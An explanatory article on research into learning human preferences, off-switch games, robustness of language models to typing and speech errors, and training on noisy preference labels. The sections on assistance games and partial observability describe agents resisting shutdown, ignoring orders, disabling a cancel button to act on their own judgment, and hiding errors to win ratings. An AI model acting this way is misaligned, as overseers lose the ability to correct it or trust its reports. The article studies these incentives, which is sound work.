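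The error in the inferred reward is small in this example, but it can be very large in longer tasks. Many different rewards predict the same behaviour at the assumed discount rate because their differences cancel out. Those differences don't cancel at the true rate, and the agent may have inferred the wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error in the discount rate. The same can happen if the agent is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

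Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for archiving are very close in squared distance, yet they make opposite actions optimal. Skalse and Abate instead compare how rewards rank policies, ignoring the strength of preferences. The drawback is that this measure doesn't reflect how little someone with a very weak preference loses if the agent gets it backwards. They also note that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour equally well, which violates another of Hong and colleagues' conditions.

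A better model of people will often give better inferences, but there is no general guarantee that a nearly correct model is safe. Skalse and Abate recommend examining a learned reward before relying on it, and combining behaviour with other evidence. Developers could also rule out implausible rewards in advance, which would remove some of the worst cases as long as they don't rule out the true reward.

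### Assistance games and the off switch

An agent that may have misunderstood what someone wants has a reason to let them stop it. Researchers study this using assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the machine has to learn about it from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the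 action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some reports. Deletion is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the agent defers, the person allows a good deletion with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

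0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. As the agent becomes more confident, the limit falls:

| Probability that deletion is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that leans towards acting will defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is. A larger possible loss makes it more willing to defer. If a good deletion gains 10 and a bad one loses 40, an agent that is 90% confident the deletion is good should defer to anyone who is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

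Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use noisy rationality instead of a fixed error rate, so the person errs more often when little is at stake. They describe the robot's belief about the value of the action with a bell curve that has mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

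They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is confident that it should keep driving, and a button press by the toddler is weak evidence that something is wrong. Both are reasons for the car to ignore the button, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a button at all.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A robot that was too uncertain deferred more readily but was worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

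### The dispute over uncertainty and deference

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch paper, argues that uncertainty about human preferences can make machines safer. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave the off switch alone if it treats their use of the switch as evidence about their preferences.

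This would make the machine corrigible, a term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Critics doubt that uncertainty alone can make a machine corrigible.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), from Russell's own group, studies a robot that receives an order at every step but can choose a different action. If its model of the person is correct, a robot that infers what the person wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. But as it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available.

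That is a good outcome only if the model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose an agent considers only the age and size of reports, but the person also cares about a court order to preserve some of them. If the person tells the agent to keep a large, old report, the instruction looks like a mistake to the agent. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

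Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one makes sense under any preferences its model can represent. If too many do not, the robot assumes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. In simulations, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features without worsening the results of the others.

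*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the error is in the machine's code. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In one of Carey's examples, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has flipped a sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says.

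In 5% of cases the machine has the faulty code and the risky action is harmful. These cases reduce the average result by 2.5, and the person can gain at most 2 in the others, so the machine is not worth using. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine also ignores the instruction to switch off. That machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, but every possibility it considers favours the same action.

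If programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. Carey then lets the machine avoid the situation in which the switch works, and the expected loss returns. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it stop even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly matches what it would lose by stopping also fails, because even the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch can change its decision. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as few assumptions as possible, for example on one small, verified piece of code.

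Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which funded Carey's work, raises a different objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. People might tell a machine to let them switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. According to LessWrong's page on fully updated deference, the machine may do better to learn what they know by observing them, after which it has no further reason to defer.

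The folder example shows how this could happen. With a 0.6 probability that deletion is good and a person who errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. Now suppose the agent can disable the cancel button, read the team's messages, and work out with 95% accuracy whether deletion is good. Acting only when the messages favour it is worth

0.6 × 10 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.05 = 5.5

so the agent does better by disabling the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

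Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that this agent has done nothing wrong. If it has correctly learned what the person wants and makes fewer mistakes than they do, a veto would make the result worse, as with the toddler. An agent whose beliefs allow for every serious possibility should become confident only when the evidence justifies it.

Critics doubt that anyone can give a machine such beliefs. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but this uncertainty doesn't help anyone who objects to the paperclips themselves. Carey argues that a corrigible machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers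 would need shortcuts, which could contain errors. In response to Milli and colleagues' proposed test, Carey points out that a system that detects only some kinds of error will remain incorrigible when it has the others.

The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether the possibilities a machine considers will include the truth. If they do, deference fades as the machine learns, and little is lost. But deference can fade in the same way when the truth is missing, because the machine's calculation relies on a faulty model. An off switch is most needed when the model is wrong, so Carey's argument for one that works regardless of the machine's beliefs seems strong. Uncertainty could still be useful alongside such a switch, because an uncertain machine has less reason to work around it. These results concern idealised agents that calculate expected reward, and they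 don't show how often a trained language model would behave this way.

### People who see only part of what happened

People often see only a tidy folder or a short report from the agent, whereas the models so far assume they know what they are judging. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback in this situation. Their raters guess what happened from what they can see and rate that guess, but the training method treats the rating as a judgement of what really happened.

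Suppose an agent's archiving script fails half the time. A success is worth 10 and a failure 0. A person who sees an error message gives a score of 0, and one who sees no errors thinks success is 90% likely and gives a 9. An agent that shows its errors gets an average score of 4.5, while one that hides them always gets 9. Both agents' work is really worth 5 on average, but training on these scores rewards hiding the errors. The agent could also spend an hour producing a detailed log that raises the score for a success from 9 to 10, even if nobody needs it.

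Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a better impression. They prove that a policy trained on such ratings that is optimal for the ratings but not for the person must have at least one of these faults compared with the best policy for the person. Estimating β would not solve the problem, because these errors are systematic.

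A developer can do better by modelling what raters saw and what they believed about the rest. In some cases this is enough to recover the true reward. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases several different rewards would produce the same ratings, so more feedback from those raters can't distinguish them. Someone then has to find out what the raters couldn't see, or show them the consequences, as in the shopping chatbot experiment.

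*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational, because the machine knows something relevant that the person doesn't. Letting the two communicate never reduces the best result they can achieve together. But if they can exchange only a limited amount of information, communication sometimes makes the machine defer less.

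## Experiments that corrupt the input: typing errors, speech and background sound

Researchers test how trained language models handle corrupted signals by taking questions with known answers, damaging them in a controlled way, and comparing a model's answers to the clean and damaged versions. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent drop in accuracy must come from the damage.

The drop has to be consistent because models don't always answer the same question the same way. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) scored the same clean questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These random switches go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out over many questions.

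### Typed and spoken questions

Hu and colleagues built HIVE, a set of seventeen kinds of text corruption. Six imitate typing errors, and the other eleven imitate the text a model receives when someone speaks, including the rewriting that some dictation tools do before passing the words on. They applied these corruptions to six benchmarks: three of maths word problems, one of programming tasks and two of multiple-choice questions. They tested five fairly small open models and scored about 550,000 outputs.

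The table gives some of the results as relative changes, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as −10%.

| Change to the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conversational transcript with "um", false starts and run-on sentences | −7.4% |
| The same transcript without the filler words | −7.6% |
| The same transcript with tighter wording but the same order | −7.0% or −8.1%, depending on the rewriting model |
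| The same transcript compressed into concise textbook form | −24.1% |
| Transcript in the style of a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Clean text with filler words added | −4.4% |
| Clean text with a few sound-alike words, such as "weak" for "week" | −0.4% |
| Letters replaced by a neighbouring key | −5.0% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | −2.8% |
| Missing spaces | −0.9% |

On average, the spoken-style transcripts and rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.7%, while typing errors lowered it by 3.0%. The compressing rewrite accounts for much of the difference, and without it the average drop for spoken versions would be 6.8%. In maths and programming, where the model has to construct an answer, spoken versions scored 6 to 7 percentage points below typed ones, but there was no reliable difference on multiple-choice questions.

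Models coped well with typing errors until about 12% of the words contained one. Accuracy then fell quickly, and on one set of maths problems it dropped by 30 to 40 points when every word contained an error. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three errors in each of a fifth of the words were about twice as damaging as one error in each of half the words, although the total number of errors was similar.

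Adding filler words to clean text lowered accuracy, but deleting them from the conversational transcripts did not improve it, so something else about those transcripts must also lower accuracy. To find out what, Hu and colleagues examined 20 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in the written version but not in the conversational one. None of the failures was an arithmetic mistake, and in 11 cases the model dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing. One problem involved two DVDs, already played 356 and 135 times, each of which breaks after 1,000 plays. Given the written version, the model correctly answered that 1,509 plays were left. In the conversational version, the facts ran together in one long sentence, and the model applied the limit of 1,000 to both DVDs combined and answered 509.

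### Clean-up that removes evidence

Hu and colleagues explain most of these results by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words in which a language model reads text. For each kind of corruption, they measured the share of the clean question's tokens that survived. That share predicted the loss of accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across 18 kinds of change, while the number of new tokens predicted very little. The compressing rewrite kept only 52% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy the most, while the sound-alike words kept 99% and hardly lowered it.

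The drop in accuracy doesn't depend only on how many of the original tokens remain. Moving the question to the front of a problem kept 96% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Adding filler words also reduced accuracy somewhat, although nearly all the original tokens remained intact.

The compressing rewrite is the most worrying result for developers, because it is meant to clean up the input. It removes hesitations and shortens the question, but it also removes words that showed how the facts were related. The person and the model that answers may not detect the loss.

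The 24.1% figure probably overstates the danger from current dictation products. Hu and colleagues simulated the dictation tool with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and an automatic judge found that only 73% of the questions it compressed kept their original meaning. On those questions the loss was 14.9%, still about twice the loss from the unedited conversational transcript, so changes of meaning explain only part of the harm. Lighter editing that kept the clauses in order had little effect either way.

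Hu and colleagues advise developers of dictation tools not to restructure what the user said. A developer who wants tidy text could send the original transcript with it, much as a dialogue system can keep several readings of an uncertain phrase, but HIVE does not test this approach.

Extra training did not easily fix the problem. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give its usual correct answers to corrupted questions. This closed the accuracy gap between clean and conversational questions, but mainly because accuracy on clean questions fell from 60.9% to 58.0%. Gentler training preserved accuracy on clean questions but did not close the gap.

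### Whether more reasoning repairs the damage

Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, on 164 maths problems with this feature on and off. With reasoning on, the loss from random wrong letters fell from 7.3 points to zero, and the loss from hitting neighbouring keys fell from 6.8 points to 1.8. The loss from conversational transcripts fell only slightly, from 6.4 to 5.5, and the loss from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5.

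This fits the token account. If someone types "paoer", the model can work out from the rest of the sentence that the word is "paper". The model has less to work from when a rewrite has removed the words that link a limit to each DVD separately, and if it misreads the problem, it can reason carefully towards the wrong answer. But a difference of one point here is fewer than two questions, so the small changes mean little.

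A larger test suggests the opposite. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a neighbouring-key error into 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any in HIVE, fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off. It fell further with reasoning set to high, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

The disagreement may come partly from how the studies treated numbers. Hu and colleagues never put typing errors into numbers, while Zhu and colleagues found that most failures on maths problems involved them. A model can often recover a misspelled word from its context, but it usually can't recover a quantity. This might explain why reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4, but not why it made the model do worse. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, also reports that reasoning models were less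 robust than others in most scenarios, often because they failed to filter out noisy information. On current evidence, a developer can't assume that a model that reasons better will also cope better with errors.

The results of the two typing studies also differ on filler words, which had almost no effect in Zhu and colleagues' tests. But Hu and colleagues added a filler about every four tokens, often in the middle of a phrase, while Zhu and colleagues added far fewer and placed them at natural pauses.

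Zhu and colleagues agree that damage to tokens is central. A typing error can split a familiar word into unusual fragments, which attract too much attention (the weight a model gives to each token as it processes the others). In an experiment on four models, they restored the attention pattern from the clean question but left the damaged tokens in place, and accuracy fell further. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the models, though these figures are rough because each test used only 100 questions. Here too, clean-up did not reliably restore accuracy, whether by spell-checking, asking the model to repair the question first or using a stronger model for the repair.

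### Typing errors in twelve languages

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages. Their program bases its typing errors on each language's keyboard layout. For example, it swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. In most of the languages they checked, people judged these errors more natural than random ones.

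Even when only 10% of the words contained errors, most models became less accurate, and accuracy fell more on maths than on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models usually lost less accuracy. In the Gemma family, the loss shrank from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, although the Qwen family showed no such trend. The losses also differed by language. Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali, while Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian and nothing in English. The same typing errors may therefore reduce accuracy more for people who write in languages with less training data.

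Zhao and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned models were more accurate on clean questions, but in many cases they lost at least as many points to typing errors as the untuned versions did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning relies too heavily on clean prompts, which would make it an example of clean-signal design. But a model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose, so the comparison shows only that tuning may increase vulnerability.

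The type of artificial error can have a large effect on the results. On maths problems with errors in 70% of the words, one Gemma model got 38.8% right with the keyboard-based errors, 16.4% with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and 12.0% with random errors. With errors in 10% of the words, the keyboard and Wikipedia errors gave almost the same score. Real messages rarely contain errors in most of their words, so the results at 10% are a better guide to ordinary use.

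Taking a majority vote over several answers is a common way to improve accuracy, and it also works on corrupted questions. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025), using a vote among 25 answers instead of a single answer raised average accuracy from 66% to 77%. However, accuracy on questions with Wikipedia misspellings stayed about 8 points below accuracy on clean ones, regardless of the number of answers. Voting cancels a model's random mistakes, but all 25 answers start from the same corrupted question, so voting doesn't cancel the misreadings that question tends to cause.

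### Noise, hesitation and other voices

Many voice assistants now process sound directly instead of first turning it into text. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 22 such models by adding background sound or the disruptions of natural speech to 2,300 spoken questions. They scored each model by the share of its normal accuracy that it kept, so 1 means no loss.

| Disruption | Average score |
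|---|---|
| Background music | 0.97 |
| White noise | 0.88 |
| Other people talking quietly | 0.88 |
| Pauses | 0.90 |
| Filler words | 0.89 |
| Repeated sounds and words, such as "ca-ca-capital" | 0.76 |
| A mistaken question followed by a correction | 0.74 |
| Irrelevant talk, then "let's start over" and the question | 0.48 |

On average, background sound therefore did less harm than several things that speakers do themselves, but models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio was among the best at handling hesitant speech but kept only 0.20 of its accuracy under white noise. When speakers started over, 14 models scored below 0.3 and the other eight scored at least 0.87, so the problem is solvable.

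An older design, in which a speech recogniser produces a transcript and passes it to a language model, did better than most of the newer ones. When Liu and colleagues paired the recogniser Whisper with GPT-4o, the pair averaged 0.95. In the loudest white noise it still scored 0.70, while a pair with a weaker recogniser, Wav2Vec, scored 0.09.

Models kept 95% of their accuracy when speakers repeated whole words, but only 65% when they repeated sounds anywhere within a word. The larger drop matters for fairness because it could affect people whose speech is disrupted by conditions such as Parkinson's disease or stroke, the group Liu and colleagues were concerned about. Their test used synthetic speech, so it can show a likely problem for these speakers but not its size.

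Handling a customer-service call is also harder than answering a question. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 simulated calls, such as requests to change a flight or return an order, and checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. The agents completed 31–51% of the tasks with clear American speech, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text, but it could reason at length before each reply, so mishearing doesn't explain the whole gap between text and clear speech.

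Accents reduced performance the most overall, but the effect varied by company. They lowered the performance of xAI's agent by 38% relative to clear speech and hardly affected Google's. A person with an unfamiliar accent could therefore get much worse service from one product than from another, and might have no way of knowing why.

A microphone also picks up people who are not the user. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old reports, and a colleague across the room says "no, all of them". An agent that assumes there is only one speaker will think the user has corrected the request, and may delete every report.

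*Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of interruption with 2,000 synthetic recordings. A good response takes account of a useful remark from the second speaker and ignores an irrelevant one. ChatGPT-4o-audio and four open models did this only 19% to 24% of the time. ChatGPT-4o-audio gave almost identical answers when a single voice spoke the same words, so it was apparently ignoring the change of speaker.

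Despite its low strategy score, ChatGPT-4o-audio received 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness on the interrupted recordings from an automatic judge, close to the 4.16 for a model that Lee and colleagues had trained for the task. The strategy score was low partly because it was based on a definition of good behaviour that the other models had never been given.

An open model's strategy score rose only from 24% to 37% when it was told that several people were in the room and how to treat the second speaker. Training raised the score to 83%, but the first trained version also treated 86% of the single-voice recordings as interruptions, because it had learned to recognise the kind of thing an interrupter says. Lee and colleagues then added training pairs with the same words in one voice and in two, which reduced false alarms to 16%. On 100 real recordings, the trained model followed the strategy 60%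 of the time, compared with 17% before training.

### Patients' messages

In most of these tests, corrupted input makes a model less accurate on questions with one right answer. In medicine, small changes to a message can also shift a model's advice in a particular direction. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) changed the spelling, spacing, tone or gender markers in 208 patient cases while leaving the medical facts alone. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a test or referral.

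Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining change, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
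| Uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last column includes only cases that clinicians had answered. Typing errors made the advice less stable but didn't clearly push it towards less care. Dramatic language systematically pushed the advice towards less care. In a separate test, where models diagnosed illnesses from case descriptions or simulated conversations, typing errors reduced accuracy by about 7%.

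Women fared worse on several measures. After the researchers added extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Across most of the changes, models were also more likely to wrongly tell women than men not to see a clinician. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed. The researchers used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little computer experience, but no such patients wrote the messages, so the study is weaker evidence of how those groups would fare.

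Tone can be information rather than noise, since a clinician might reasonably respond to how worried a patient sounds. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered the same three questions about original and altered cases. Changes of gender and tone shifted the models' decisions more than the students'. The students were more sensitive to AI rewriting, and recommended more care at home and fewer tests when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary. This shift isn't necessarily a mistake, but it suggests that software that tidies a patient's words can also change what a human reader decides.

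### Asking the speaker to repeat

Most of these tests give a point for the right answer and nothing for any other response, so a model that is only 10% sure scores higher on average by guessing than by saying it couldn't make out the question. The scores measure how well models guess the right answer from noisy input, but not whether they would notice a problem and ask for clarification when a mistake could delete someone's files. In HIVE, each question is a single message, so a model that asked for clarification could not have received a reply.

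*Pardon?* (2026) masks the part of a recording that contains the information needed for an answer. A model scores a point if it says that something is missing or asks the speaker to repeat it, and nothing if it guesses. Asking the speaker to repeat an intact recording also scores nothing, so a model can't do well by asking every time.

Ray and colleagues told the voice agents in the customer-service test to have callers spell names, email addresses and order numbers letter by letter, and to ask for the spelling again if an identity check failed. The agents still completed at most 38% of the tasks under realistic conditions. When a caller repeats something, the new audio is noisy too, and the agent has to transcribe the letters correctly, combine them with what it heard before and use the result in the right place.

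## Training experiments with faulty human feedback

The public datasets that developers use to train assistants contain some wrong labels, but nobody has established how many. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for five of these datasets.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Examples checked | Share flagged as doubtful |
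|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that normally trains a model on the rest of the data to predict each label, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. Flagged labels were hard to predict but not necessarily wrong, and nobody rechecked them by hand. The predictions of a model that had learned nothing would differ from about half the labels. The 47.77% estimate for SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, could mean either that the votes are close to random or that the model failed to learn what the voters liked. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025)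 cites a lower estimate of 25% to 30% for HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant.

Cleanlab can also miss errors that follow a pattern. If 70% of raters wrongly prefer deleting the old reports, as in the earlier example, a model trained on the labels learns to predict that preference. Cleanlab might then flag the correct labels, the 30% that favour archiving. A low figure such as 1.44% shows that the labels are consistent, but many of them could still be wrong.

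### Disagreement and error

Two people can give different labels without either making a mistake. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate noisy feedback with two pairs of responses. In the first, the user asks for an appointment at 10 AM and one response changes it to 2 PM, so a rater who prefers that response has almost certainly made an error. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. The researchers accept that both are reasonable, but they still assume that practical help is the true preference and count choosing sympathy as noise, even though raters who choose it may simply want something different.

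Im and Li distinguish between mislabelled data, where a fraction of the labels are flipped at random, and uncertain data, where errors follow the noisy rationality model and so are most common when the two responses are nearly equal. Both definitions assume one true reward, so neither covers a population whose members want different things.

The distinction matters because a developer who treats disagreement as error can erase a minority. Suppose 60% of people prefer practical help, 40% prefer sympathy, and every label is sincere. If the developer assumes that 40% of labels are flipped, the estimated true share of people who prefer practical help is

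(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 1

so the developer concludes that everyone prefers practical help. A better response to this disagreement would be to find out which kind of help each user wants.

### Why ordinary DPO trusts every label

For each labelled pair of responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) calculates a margin:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

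Here π is the probability that the model gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that it gave before this training began. The constant β, which the developer sets, is unrelated to the β that measured human reliability earlier. The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen response, relative to its starting point, by more than that of the rejected one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

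loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

The loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.049 at a margin of 3. The formula doesn't account for wrong labels, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model can always reduce it by moving further towards the label.

The fraction inside the logarithm can be read as the model's probability that the label is right. DPO pushes the model towards the label with a strength of 1 minus this probability, so the push is only 0.05 when the probability is 95%, but 0.95 when it is 5%. A wrong label that contradicts what the model has learned from the other labels therefore has an especially strong influence.

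Random errors would do limited damage if many people labelled each pair. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the best margin for a pair is then log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favour the first response. If 90% of people prefer that response and 20% of labels are flipped, q falls from 0.90 to 0.74 and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The model becomes less confident but still prefers the right response. In practice, many pairs have only one label, and a model that trains for long enough can memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging them out over similar pairs.

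### Correcting for a known error rate

If the developer knows that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, there is a way to undo the effect on average. Let L(right) be the ordinary loss on the correct label and L(wrong) the loss on the opposite label. The developer wants a corrected loss C whose average over the random flips equals the loss on clean data:

(1 − ε) × C(right) + ε × C(wrong) = L(right)

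(1 − ε) × C(wrong) + ε × C(right) = L(wrong)

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − ε), multiplying the second by ε and subtracting removes C(wrong). What remains on the left is C(right) × [(1 − ε)² − ε²], and the bracket simplifies to 1 − 2ε. So

C(right) = [(1 − ε) × L(right) − ε × L(wrong)] / (1 − 2ε)

and C(wrong) is the same with the two losses swapped. During training the developer doesn't need to know which labels are correct. The formula takes (1 − ε) times the loss on the label as given, subtracts ε times the loss on the flipped label, and divides by 1 − 2ε.

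Suppose that ε is 0.2 and the model's margin in favour of the truly better response is 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 on a correct label and 1.313 on a wrong one. The corrected losses are

(0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020

(0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647

Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, the same as on clean data. Without the correction it would be 0.513.

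The correction widens the gap between the losses on a right and a wrong label from 1 to 1.67 in this example, and would widen it to 5 if ε were 0.4. Each label therefore has more influence, so the developer needs more data for the errors to cancel. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

### Other ways to allow for wrong labels

Label smoothing also uses an error rate, but it adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. With ε = 0.2, it trains on 0.8 times the loss on the given label plus 0.2 times the loss on the flipped label. This total is lowest when the model is 80% sure of the given label, so smoothing discourages greater confidence, but averaging the total over label errors does not give the loss on the correct labels.

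In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take a third approach, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). Their loss accounts for the chance ε that a label was flipped. If the model gives probability p to the label being right, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The table uses their formulas to compare how strongly each method pushes the model towards a label when ε is 0.2.

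| Model's probability that the label is right | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Average-preserving correction | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The average-preserving correction pushes the model harder towards every label, including the wrong ones, than ordinary DPO does. It relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh the wrong ones. FA-DPO gives little weight to a label that the model already rates as implausible. That helps when the model is right, but it also makes a mistaken model slower to learn from a correct label.

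Distributionally robust training doesn't require a known error rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DPO-PRO, which starts with an estimate q of how often raters would prefer the first response. It considers a range of values around q and trains on whichever value is worst for the current model. The range extends by √(ρ × q × (1 − q)) in each direction, where ρ is the level of caution the developer chooses. With ρ = 0.1 and raters split 60–40, the range runs from about 0.45 to 0.75. Since this includes 0.5, the model's safest choice is to have no preference between the responses. With raters split 99–1, the range stays close to 0.99, so the model can still learn a strong preference.

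DPO-PRO requires an estimate of how divided the raters are, for example from several people's votes or from asking an AI judge repeatedly. With only one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the range shrinks to zero and the method becomes ordinary DPO. A developer can avoid this by replacing the label with a softer value such as 0.9, but this treats every pair as equally doubtful.

Filtering removes doubtful labels. SelectiveRM, the filter that Pan and colleagues tested alongside their estimates, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses. If the developer estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, the filter keeps the 80% that fit those predictions best. It relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail when errors look systematic.

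### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

To test these methods, researchers usually take a dataset they consider clean, flip some of its training labels, and test the trained model on labels they didn't change. Because they know which labels they flipped, they can measure how much of the added error each method corrects. But several of these experiments treat HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as clean, so any systematic errors in the original labels count as correct, and a method scores higher for reproducing them.

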